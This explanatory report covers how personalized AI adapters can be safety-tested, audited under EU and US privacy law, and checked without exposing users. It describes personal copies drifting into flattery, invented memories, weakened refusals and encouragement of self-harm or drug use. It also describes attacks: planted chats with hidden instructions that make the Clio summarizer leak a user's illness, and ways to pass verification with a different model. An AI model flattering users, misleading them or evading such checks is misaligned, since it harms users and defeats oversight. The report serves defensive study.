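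Such a filter takes some computation for every message and requires only the current conversation. A personalized filter such as *PSG-Agent* also requires the user's chat history, which it turns into rules on what the assistant may say, which tools it may use and what it may remember. Even with that history, a filter that checks one answer at a time could easily miss flattery that develops over months.

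A test gate has to check every new version before the user gets it, but the test can be short. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines a gate with projection during training. After each round of training, it sends the model 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original rate, it trains the model for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current data.

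When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, its combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 24.9 with ordinary LoRA, but only to 81.6 with SafeAnchor. Most of SafeAnchor's benefit came from projection. After three rounds, the gate had added only 1.5 points.

SafeAnchor still lost about two points per round. Each round used 5,000 examples, which is more than the number of requests Maya makes in a year. Her copy might lose less than two points a year if the loss depends on the amount of text, but weekly training could cause a much larger loss if it depends on the number of updates.

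A gate with 200 prompts also misses moderate changes. Suppose the base model refuses 95% of harmful requests, so the gate stops copies that refuse fewer than 90.25%. Among a million unchanged copies, the gate would stop about 2,700 by chance at each update. Yet a copy whose failure rate had risen from 5% to 8% would pass about four times out of five.

The gate took 4.8 minutes on two GPUs, and finding the safety directions took another 12.4 minutes per round. Together, they used more computation than the 20 GPU minutes OPPU needs to train an adapter, though faster software could shorten the test. The test needs only the adapter and standard prompts, but the corrective training uses Maya's data again.

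If a new version fails, the provider can roll back to the last one that passed, which requires storing old versions. It can also switch off Maya's adapter, so that her next message goes to the base model. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends offering such a fallback because personalization can amplify a preference that the system inferred wrongly. Rollback needs no user data, but someone has to notice the fault, and earlier versions may have it too.

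Periodic rebuilding replaces the old adapter with a new one trained from the base model. This can clear errors that have built up over many updates, but not errors that come from the user's history. If a user spent months rewarding flattering answers, a rebuilt copy would learn to flatter them again. Rebuilding also requires the provider to keep each user's full history and pay for a complete training run.

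### Adding tests for flattery and false memories

A gate can test for sycophancy if the test takes little enough compute to run on every copy. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that judges whether one statement follows from another to sort answers into appropriate personalization, general answers, sycophancy and failures. The method agreed closely with human ratings and ran up to 2,100 times faster than a large language model acting as judge. To test a personal copy this way, the provider would have to supply some information about the user's preferences.

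The test should also cover more than one kind of conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, across nine leading models, personalization made models challenge users' assumptions more when giving advice but abandon their own position more often when acting as a social peer. These models received personal information in their context, so copies with personal weights might behave differently. Still, a gate that tested only advice could approve a copy that gives in whenever Maya argues with it as a friend.

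Catching false memories requires comparing the model's claims with what the user actually said. A filter could look for phrases such as "you told me" and check the claims against Maya's notes before she sees the answer. The provider would then have to keep written notes alongside the weights, which removes part of the reason for storing facts in the weights.

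## What do privacy laws let a provider or auditor inspect?

In the European Union, a provider needs a legal ground to run even an automatic safety test on Maya's copy, because her adapter is almost certainly personal data. The provider can usually find one, though health information makes it harder. In the United States, federal law mostly restricts whom a provider may show her data to and leaves the provider fairly free to inspect it. The newer AI safety laws in both places barely cover individual copies, so a provider may be allowed to test them but not required to.

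### Is an adapter personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that whether this includes general trained models must be assessed case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting anyone's data out of it, whether by analysing its weights or by asking it questions.

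A general model trained on billions of web pages might pass this test, since most people's details may not be recoverable from it. A personal adapter is much more likely to fail. The EDPB says a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people whose data trained it. Its examples are a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice, and a model designed to answer questions about a specific person from its training data. An adapter that names Maya's cardiologist fits the second example, and one that writes emails in her style is close to the first.

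Adapters trained on preferences are less obviously personal data. A reader can't interpret LINEUP's eight numbers for Maya, but the provider stores them under her account and uses them to decide how the assistant treats her. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam papers, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content. On that reading, the eight numbers are personal data too.

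The GDPR can apply to an adapter even though it is only a list of numbers. The EDPB says that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded, and that what someone extracts from a model can be personal data even if it is inaccurate. If Maya's copy encodes a peanut allergy she doesn't have, she could therefore ask the provider to correct the error under Article 16.

The law is less clear when the provider removes Maya's name and sends the adapter to an outside auditor. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people. An auditor could argue that the same reasoning applies to an unnamed adapter. But the search-history adapters that Wigbels and colleagues trained improved predictions more on their own user's pages than on other people's. Someone with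 Maya's public posts might be able to use that difference to pick out her adapter, although nobody has shown that this works across a large number of adapters.

### Legal grounds for a safety test

If the adapter is personal data, then running 500 standard prompts through it is processing, even though no employee sees Maya's messages. The most natural legal ground for this is legitimate interest. The provider must have a lawful, specific and real interest, the test must be necessary for it, and Maya's interests must not outweigh it. The EDPB gives improving threat detection as an example of a possible legitimate interest, and checking whether a copy helps with bomb-making is similar enough to count as one.

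The more intrusive an inspection is, the harder it is to show that it is necessary. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose and whether the amount of data is proportionate. A provider could more easily justify running standard prompts on every copy than having an auditing agent read everyone's training data. If a copy fails and its answers don't explain the problem, the provider could then open that copy's training data. Data minimization also applies to the results. A score for each category of harm reveals less about Maya than full transcripts do.

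If a provider relies on legitimate interest, Maya can object. The provider may then continue only if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A risk to other people would be a stronger reason than a risk that her copy flatters her. The provider could also make safety tests part of the contract for a personal copy, but regulators read "necessary for the contract" narrowly, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the tests qualify.

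Health data is a bigger obstacle. Article 9 bans the processing of sensitive data, including information about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling against Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. This is a particular problem for adapters, because Maya's allergy is mixed into the same few million numbers as her taste in films.

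A provider could ask for explicit consent when a user turns on personal training, and say plainly that it covers both training and safety tests. Consent must be freely given, and the user can withdraw it. If she does, the provider could stop running her personal copy and give her the base model, which seems fairer than keeping an untested copy in use. Some lawyers might object that consent isn't freely given if refusing means losing the feature, though others could reply that a provider can't responsibly offer a personal copy without testing it.

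Article 35 requires a written data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A fleet would almost certainly need one because it combines sensitive data, new technology and a large number of users. One assessment could cover the common training and testing procedure, but it would have to consider unusual users as well as the average one. The EDPB also expects a company that claims its model is anonymous to document how it tested the model's resistance to attacks such as membership inference.

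An outside auditor's legal duties depend on who directs the audit. An auditor who follows the provider's instructions is a "processor" and must work under a contract that meets the requirements of Article 28 of the GDPR. The more an auditor decides for itself what to look for and why, the more likely it is to be a "controller", which must have its own legal ground for processing the data.

### Access and erasure

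Maya can ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. An 8.4 MB file of weights would be faithful but hardly intelligible. The provider could also give her any history it still has from training her model, and the model's test results, which are information about her. The law is unsettled on whether she could insist on the weights themselves, because the right to a copy must not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets.

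If Maya withdraws her consent and the provider has no other legal ground for processing her data, she can demand erasure under Article 17. The provider must then delete her adapter without undue delay and, in principle, its old versions and backups. It must also tell any auditor who received the adapter about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she wants only the information about her penicillin allergy erased, the provider would have to retrain or discard the adapter, because instructing the model not to mention the allergy would leave the information in the weights.

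Even after the provider deletes Maya's file, her data may still be recoverable from shared parts of the system if the provider also used it to train a hypernetwork or the pieces that Per-Pcs puts into other users' adapters. Under the EDPB's test, the provider would have to show that nobody could reasonably recover her data from those parts before calling them anonymous. Her cardiologist and her friends can also have rights, because her adapter may contain information about them.

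### Copies trained at home

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. If Maya trains an adapter on her own computer, from her own emails, and is the only one who uses it, she has no duties under the GDPR towards the friends whose messages it was trained on. She would probably lose this exemption if she published the adapter, because in *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice refused it to a woman who had put information about her colleagues on a public website.

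The exemption covers Maya but not a company that processes her data for its own purposes. A company that only supplies software and never receives her data may have few GDPR duties, but it also has no copy to test. If it wanted the app to fetch her adapter from her phone, the ePrivacy Directive would apply. The directive requires consent before anyone reads information stored on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The company could argue that safety tests are part of the service, but asking for her consent is legally much safer.

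The same directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but it probably doesn't cover a chat between Maya and her assistant, because EU telecoms law defines the relevant messaging services as services for exchanges between people. Emails and messages from her friends are exchanges between people, so a messaging company that trained an adapter on them, or opened them later to explain a failed test, would need to consider the confidentiality rules as well as the GDPR.

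### The pending changes to the GDPR

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the AI Act, is already law. The separate Digital Omnibus that would change the GDPR is still a proposal, so a provider in December 2026 has to follow the existing GDPR.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this because it would weaken protection and go beyond the Court's case law (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed, adopting a position in October 2026 that keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymized data. Clear standards would help an auditor who receives adapters without names, whether those standards were strict or lenient.

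The member states also want to make it easier to use personal data for AI. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that companies could train on such data under legitimate interest, a legal basis Rudl calls shaky, and that people would have a right to object. The clause would cover operating AI as well as developing it, so it could also help a provider justify safety tests. White adds that the position would let companies train on sensitive data under new safeguards.

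Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Max Schrems, the campaigner quoted in noyb's *AI*, calls it "digital expropriation" because companies' interests would usually override people's rights, with no real new safeguards. The member states' text still refers to existing duties and the right to object, however, and according to White, it clarifies the legal ground while keeping safeguards. Even on the most permissive reading, being allowed to process data for AI wouldn't oblige anyone to check a copy's safety. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the member states, so the clause may change.

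### Does the EU's AI Act reach individual copies?

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if it produces language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

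A company that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't usually become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a 7-billion-parameter model at the lower limit, a third is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Training Maya's adapter on 100,000 tokens three times, at four operations per parameter and token, takes

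4 × 7 × 10⁹ × 300,000 = 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

This is about one four-millionth of the threshold. If a startup with a million users had to add up all its adapters, it would pass the threshold after four weekly rounds of training. But the threshold concerns the modification of a model, and each adapter modifies the base separately, so it seems more natural to count them separately. Even a startup that passed the threshold would mainly have to document its changes and its new training data.

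The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is also a poor measure of lost safety, since even 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the underlying question is whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which the Commission assesses case by case. A regulator could therefore disregard the compute threshold. But it would still have to argue that one user's copy poses a risk on the scale of the whole EU market, which is hard unless the copy helps with something like a biological weapon.

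Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's reading of the guidelines, treats the original developer's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the threshold doesn't apply to them. If OpenAI trained an adapter for every user, its duty to evaluate a systemic-risk model would arguably cover how the model behaves after that training. A developer could probably meet that duty by testing a sample of copies, and nothing in this reading requires it to find the worst one.

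Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amended Act expands the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission originally proposed that the office supervise AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which would include a developer's own assistant with personal adapters.

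The Commission could plausibly use these powers to inspect some personal copies as examples of how a developer's model behaves in use. They don't give inspectors free access to Maya's copy, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and the Commission must follow its own data protection rules. The Commission would have good reason to begin with test accounts or volunteers.

Article 5 of the AI Act applies regardless of how much computation was used to train a copy. It bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The provider could face a claim under it if a personal copy learned to encourage a vulnerable user's drug habit, as the shared chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. The ban gives providers a reason to look for such copies, but it doesn't prescribe a test.

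### What American law restricts

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main federal law on stored messages. It generally exempts access that the provider authorizes, so an employee who opens Maya's chats on the provider's instructions doesn't break it. The Act mainly prevents the provider from disclosing the contents to others. Exceptions allow disclosure with the user's consent, as a necessary part of providing the service, or to protect the provider's rights or property.

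A provider that sends chats to an outside auditor could rely on consent, or argue that safety tests are incident to the service. Lawyers could dispute that the tests are incident to the service, since the assistant would work without them. They could also dispute whether the Act covers an assistant, because Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or store and process data for customers. The rules for storage and processing protect the contents of chats only if the provider isn't authorized to use those contents for other purposes, so broad terms of service could remove the protection.

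It is also unclear whether an adapter counts as the "contents" of a message. The law defines contents as information concerning a communication's substance, purport or meaning. An adapter that leads the model to output the name of Maya's doctor fits this definition fairly well, while one that only makes the model's answers shorter fits it poorly.

State law can be stricter. California's wiretap law generally requires everyone's consent to listen in on a confidential conversation. Some federal judges treat an outside company that handles a business's chats as the business's tool, while others treat it as an eavesdropper if it could use the conversations for its own purposes. An auditor that monitors live chats and keeps them to improve its own product would therefore take a larger legal risk than one that only runs standard prompts.

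California law is also more direct than EU law about whether model weights can contain personal information. Under a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy law, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. That would include Maya's adapter if it could output her address. She could then ask a company covered by the law to delete information it had collected from her, subject to exceptions such as security.

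The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could treat it as deception if a provider promised that nobody would open users' adapters and then sent them to an auditor, or if it advertised every copy as safety-tested but tested only the base model. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo company Everalbum delete users' photos and the facial recognition models developed with them. A similar order could require a provider to delete adapters.

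The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Such orders let a regulator learn about a fleet from the provider's records without inspecting individual copies.

### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The more sensible reading is that this covers the developer's main model and perhaps a new method of training personal copies. If every personal copy counted, a provider with a million users would have to publish a million reports, which can't be what the legislature intended.

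SB 53 also addresses different harms from those most drift causes. It defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A copy that gives expert help with a biological weapon could contribute to such an event, but flattery and false memories in one user's copy would not.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also focuses on large developers and their most powerful models. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. If auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, they will examine personal copies only where the plan mentions them. A developer could include a random sample of adapters in its plan or leave adapters out entirely. A startup that builds a fleet of personal copies on a small open model would probably fall outside all three laws.

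### When a court overrides deletion

A court order can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. In November, the judge ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

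The order concerned logs, not adapters. But if a lawsuit depended on what a personal copy had told its user, the adapter would be relevant evidence, and a court could order the provider to keep the version the user had talked to. The GDPR lets a provider keep data despite an erasure request when someone needs it for legal claims. However, an American order doesn't automatically justify keeping a European user's data, so a provider could face conflicting duties.

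### A copy that may encourage self-harm

Suppose a routine test suggests that a user named Daniel has a copy that encourages self-harm. The provider's least intrusive response is to switch off his adapter and let the base model answer him, which doesn't require opening any of his chats. If a program makes this decision alone and the change seriously affects him, Article 22 of the GDPR may give him a right to human review. A person should check the result in any case, because screening produces many false alarms.

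To find out whether the suspicion is right, the provider could open progressively more:

| What it opens | Ground in the EU | Position under US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| The copy's answers to standard self-harm prompts | Legitimate interest, with explicit consent for health data | The provider may generally look |
| The ratings and text that trained the copy | The same, if the answers don't explain the fault | The same, within its privacy promises |
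| Daniel's recent chats | The same if needed, or vital interests in an emergency | The same |

The GDPR lets a provider process health data to protect someone's vital interests only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Daniel would meet this condition if he were unconscious, but lawyers can disagree about whether a suicidal person who is still writing coherent messages meets it. A provider that obtained explicit consent in advance wouldn't have to decide this during a crisis.

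The provider should tell Daniel what it found and what it changed. The GDPR requires it to explain beforehand that it runs such tests, and he can ask for the results. It doesn't have to notify a privacy regulator merely because the copy gave a harmful answer, since the duty to report breaches concerns lost, altered or exposed data. If the base model counts as a systemic risk and Daniel has come to serious harm, its provider may have to report a serious incident to the AI Office.

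A provider can usually choose whether to call the emergency services, although national and state laws differ. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. That exception doesn't cover disclosure to Daniel's sister, so the provider would need his consent or another exception to show her his chats, but it could urge him to call her.

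California's SB 243, signed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Their operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If Daniel's copy is a companion of this kind, its operator would struggle to defend a procedure that works only on the base model. SB 243 therefore comes closer than SB 53 to requiring tests of personal copies, though it does not mention adapters.

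## Can a personal model be tested without exposing its user?

A provider can measure how safe its copies are on average while learning very little about any one user. Finding a particular dangerous copy is harder, because a result that singles out a copy also reveals something about its user.

Testing Maya's copy with standard prompts can expose her secrets even if the tester never opens her chats. For example, the copy's answer to a question about antibiotic doses might mention her penicillin allergy and suggest calling Dr. Vasquez, revealing both facts to anyone who reads it.

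A tester who has the adapter file can learn more. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) compares 15 membership inference attacks, which guess whether a given text was in an adapter's training data. Even with cautious training settings, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.775 (random guessing gives 0.5), and access to the base model increases the risk. The adapters were trained on ordinary language tasks, so the AUC for an adapter trained on one person's history could be higher or lower.

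Several methods limit what a tester sees, but their developers have mostly used them on shared models:

| Method | What the provider or auditor learns | What researchers have used it on |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the user's device | A score for each copy, or nothing | Personal keyboard models, for accuracy only |
| Test inside secure hardware | A score and a signed record of which model got it | A shared model |
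| Automated grader with noisy totals | Totals across many users | Transcripts of recordings |
| Aggregate analysis of chats | Descriptions of groups of conversations | Chats with shared assistants |
| Cryptographic proof | A score and a proof that it is correct | Artificial data, at the sizes of shared models |

### Tests on the user's device

Google tested personal models this way years before assistants like Maya's existed. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes a small keyboard model that predicts the next word. Each phone trained the model on 80% of its user's stored text and tested it on the other 20%. The phone uploaded only the change in accuracy, and Google received results from more than 500,000 phones. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, but one poor choice of settings lowered it by 1.9 points.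 The researchers therefore propose a gate that rejects a personal model if it makes predictions worse for its user.

A safety test could work the same way. Maya's phone would download standard prompts and a small grading model, run the test while charging, and keep the answers on the device. If her copy failed, the phone could switch to the base model without reporting the failure to anyone. This option is the most private and still protects her from a faulty copy.

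*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes an early Apple system that shows what such a test could look like for the user. Only phones whose owners had opted in took part, and owners could inspect what their phones sent. Each phone had so little test data that its results alone were too uncertain to use. A safety test with 500 standard prompts avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on how much Maya has written. But a grader small enough for a phone will make more mistakes, and a user who wants a dangerous copy may find a way to disable the gate.

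### Secure hardware and automated graders

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the server's owner can't read the data inside. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Maya's phone can check this fingerprint before it sends anything, a step called attestation.

Apple's cloud service for AI requests is a well-documented design of this general kind. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can access personal data, and that the service keeps none of it after answering. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple extends the design to NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres and promises to publish the software for inspection.

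The rule against keeping data is hard to apply to personal weights. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that the rule can hold when a service only answers requests, but not when it trains a model, because training retains data. Maya's adapter is retained data of this kind. A provider could store it encrypted and leave the key on her phone, which would release the key only to approved software. The provider could then test her copy only when her phone released the key.

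In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran safety benchmarks inside secure hardware. The model's owner and the auditor each load their material encrypted, and only an overall result and a signed record come out. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, which made it slow. At its measured speed, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with 8 minutes and $0.12 on a normal GPU.

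The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in its results imply about 48 times. The lower figure compares a GPU with an ordinary, unprotected processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the cost to as little as five times that of an unprotected GPU. Testing a million copies once would then cost about $600,000, instead of $5.8 million with the prototype.

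Much lower overheads usually measure something else. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) reports that a service running a private adapter in Intel's secure hardware took only 0.9% longer than running the same model directly inside the same protected environment. The figure therefore leaves out any slowdown from the environment itself. The experiment used a single adapter built for a task. The cloud server reported that its security components were out of date, and the test went ahead only because the researchers had chosen to accept this.

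In that system, whoever sends a prompt also receives the answer. To protect Maya from an auditor, a grader would have to run inside the secure hardware too and release only a verdict. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that Google built for ordinary data. Phones encrypt their uploads so that only approved software can open them. A small language model sorts each upload into a category, and only totals with added noise leave the hardware. Google has used this to find out which topics people record in its Recorder app. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through timing, the length of encrypted data, or similar clues.

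The same arrangement could test for false memories, because the grader could check a copy's claims against Maya's notes inside the hardware without showing the notes to anyone.

But a verdict alone can expose Maya if the auditor chooses the questions. For example, a yes-or-no answer to "Does the copy say that its user is allergic to penicillin?" reveals a fact about her. Releasing 500 verdicts could reveal up to 500 such facts. A single total between 0 and 500 contains at most log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits, as much as nine yes-or-no answers. The provider should therefore fix the prompts in advance and release only the total.

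### Aggregate analysis of conversations

A provider can also look for faults in real conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, does this without showing the conversations to researchers. Claude reads a sample of chats and answers fixed questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The system groups similar answers, drops groups with too few people or conversations, and has Claude describe the rest. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only the categories and their sizes.

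This could show that flattery was becoming more common across a fleet. It would be a poor way to find Maya's copy, because the system drops small groups and would lose a fault that only she experiences. Each study also draws a new random sample, so it can't follow one copy over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the tool on 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for signs that the assistant was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Privacy limits restricted them to single conversations, which is a serious gap if the worry is drift over months.

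Grading errors are also hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong.

The privacy of these summaries is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. They planted conversations that resembled a target's chat so that Clio would group them with it, and hid instructions in them to reveal the target's illness in the summary. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases.

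Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified none. But that audit assumed an attacker who works only from published results. Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because an attacker doesn't know when a study will take place and most planted chats wouldn't be sampled. That seems reasonable for occasional studies, but it would be much less reassuring for an audit that covered every user on a regular schedule.

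### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a language model to leave out private details. In its strict form, changing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this kind of guarantee. Google has since used it on real image-generation prompts, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

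The noise can also go in before anything leaves the phone. Suppose that each phone tests its user's copy, reports the true result with probability p, and otherwise reports the opposite. If a share f of all copies fail, the share that report a failure is

q = pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

so the provider can estimate the true rate as

f = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 20,000 copies in a million fail, and p is 75%. Then 15,000 failing copies and 245,000 passing ones report a failure. The provider sees q = 26% and calculates f = (0.26 − 0.25)/0.5 = 2%, which is correct. But if Maya's phone reports a failure, the chance that her copy failed is only 5.8%, so she can plausibly say that the report was noise.

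More truthful reports make failing copies easier to find and give users less protection:

| Chance of a true report | ε | Margin of error for the 2% estimate (95% confidence) | Copies reporting a failure | Share of those that really failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | ±0.48 points | 404,000 | 3.0% |
| 75% | 1.1 | ±0.17 points | 260,000 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 2.2 | ±0.07 points | 116,000 | 15.5% |
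| 99% | 4.6 | ±0.02 points | 29,600 | 66.9% |

A better method of adding noise can't avoid this trade-off. Under the guarantee, a report can multiply the odds that Maya's copy failed by at most e^ε. If one copy in 1,000 is unsafe, the odds start at 1 to 999. Raising them to even would take e^ε = 999, so her phone would have to report the true result 99.9% of the time, which would give her almost no privacy.

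Noise on each phone also makes rare faults hard to count. With p at 75%, the margin of error is larger than a failure rate of 0.1%. Secure hardware can count them much more accurately by adding up the true results and then adding noise once, to the total. For the same ε of 1.1, the standard method changes the total by less than three in 95% of cases. The provider would learn almost exactly how many copies had failed without learning which ones.

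Repeating the test weakens the protection. If each phone added fresh noise every week, a phone with a failing copy would report about 39 failures in a year and one with a passing copy about 13, so the provider could easily tell them apart. A phone can avoid this by repeating its first noisy answer for as long as the true result stays the same. Google's system limits how many times it can use each upload.

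### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. In the method from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without showing them. The auditor then chooses the test text, and the provider returns a score with a proof. The provider can't retrain the model to suit the test, because the new weights wouldn't match the commitment.

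A proof covering 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check it in under half a second. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete proof may take longer.

At 42 seconds per prompt, a 500-prompt test of a phone-sized copy would take about six hours. That is fast enough for one important model but far too slow for a fleet, since testing a million copies every week would occupy about 35,000 GPUs. Ordinary testing would need about 820, at the GPU speed Schnabl and colleagues measured on a larger model.

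The proof hides the weights, but an auditor can still use the score to infer what the model has learned. The score measures the probability the model assigns to the auditor's text, and Liang and colleagues list checking for memorized data among its uses. An auditor could submit the sentence "My cardiologist is Dr. Elena Vasquez" and learn from the score whether Maya's copy was probably trained on it. Someone other than the auditor would need to approve the test text.

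A proof also covers only the weights in the commitment. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show that a provider can pass such checks while running a much smaller model than it advertises. In a fleet, a provider could more simply commit to a safe copy, prove that it passed, and give Maya a different one. To prevent this, the provider would have to tie every answer she receives to the tested weights, as Schnabl and colleagues' system does with signed records. *VeriLoRA* (2025) offers proofs that LoRA training followed the stated procedure, but correct training can still produce an unsafe copy.

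### When the user likes the drift

Maya can read all of her copy's answers without any loss of privacy, so she could test it herself. An app could show the copy's answers next to the base model's and let her decide whether to report a problem. This would work well for catching false memories, since she knows, for example, whether she has a peanut allergy.

Asking users to compare their own copies with the base model would work badly for detecting flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that users of a shared model gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Someone whose copy had learned from their own ratings might like its responses even more, and see any difference from the base model as an improvement.

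Voluntary tests can make a fleet look safer than it is if users whose copies would fail are less likely to agree to them. Suppose 2% of copies would fail, and 60% of users with passing copies agree to a test but only 20% of users with failing copies do. The failure rate among tested copies would be about 0.7%, roughly a third of the true rate.

Asking for consent when Maya first turns on personal training would reduce this bias, because her copy wouldn't have drifted yet. She could agree to let her phone switch off a copy that fails testing, without telling the provider if the fault mainly affects her. For faults that endanger other people, such as help with making a bomb, the provider could require a report that names the copy. Users would have to know about that exception before they agreed, and those who most needed testing might choose a provider without it.
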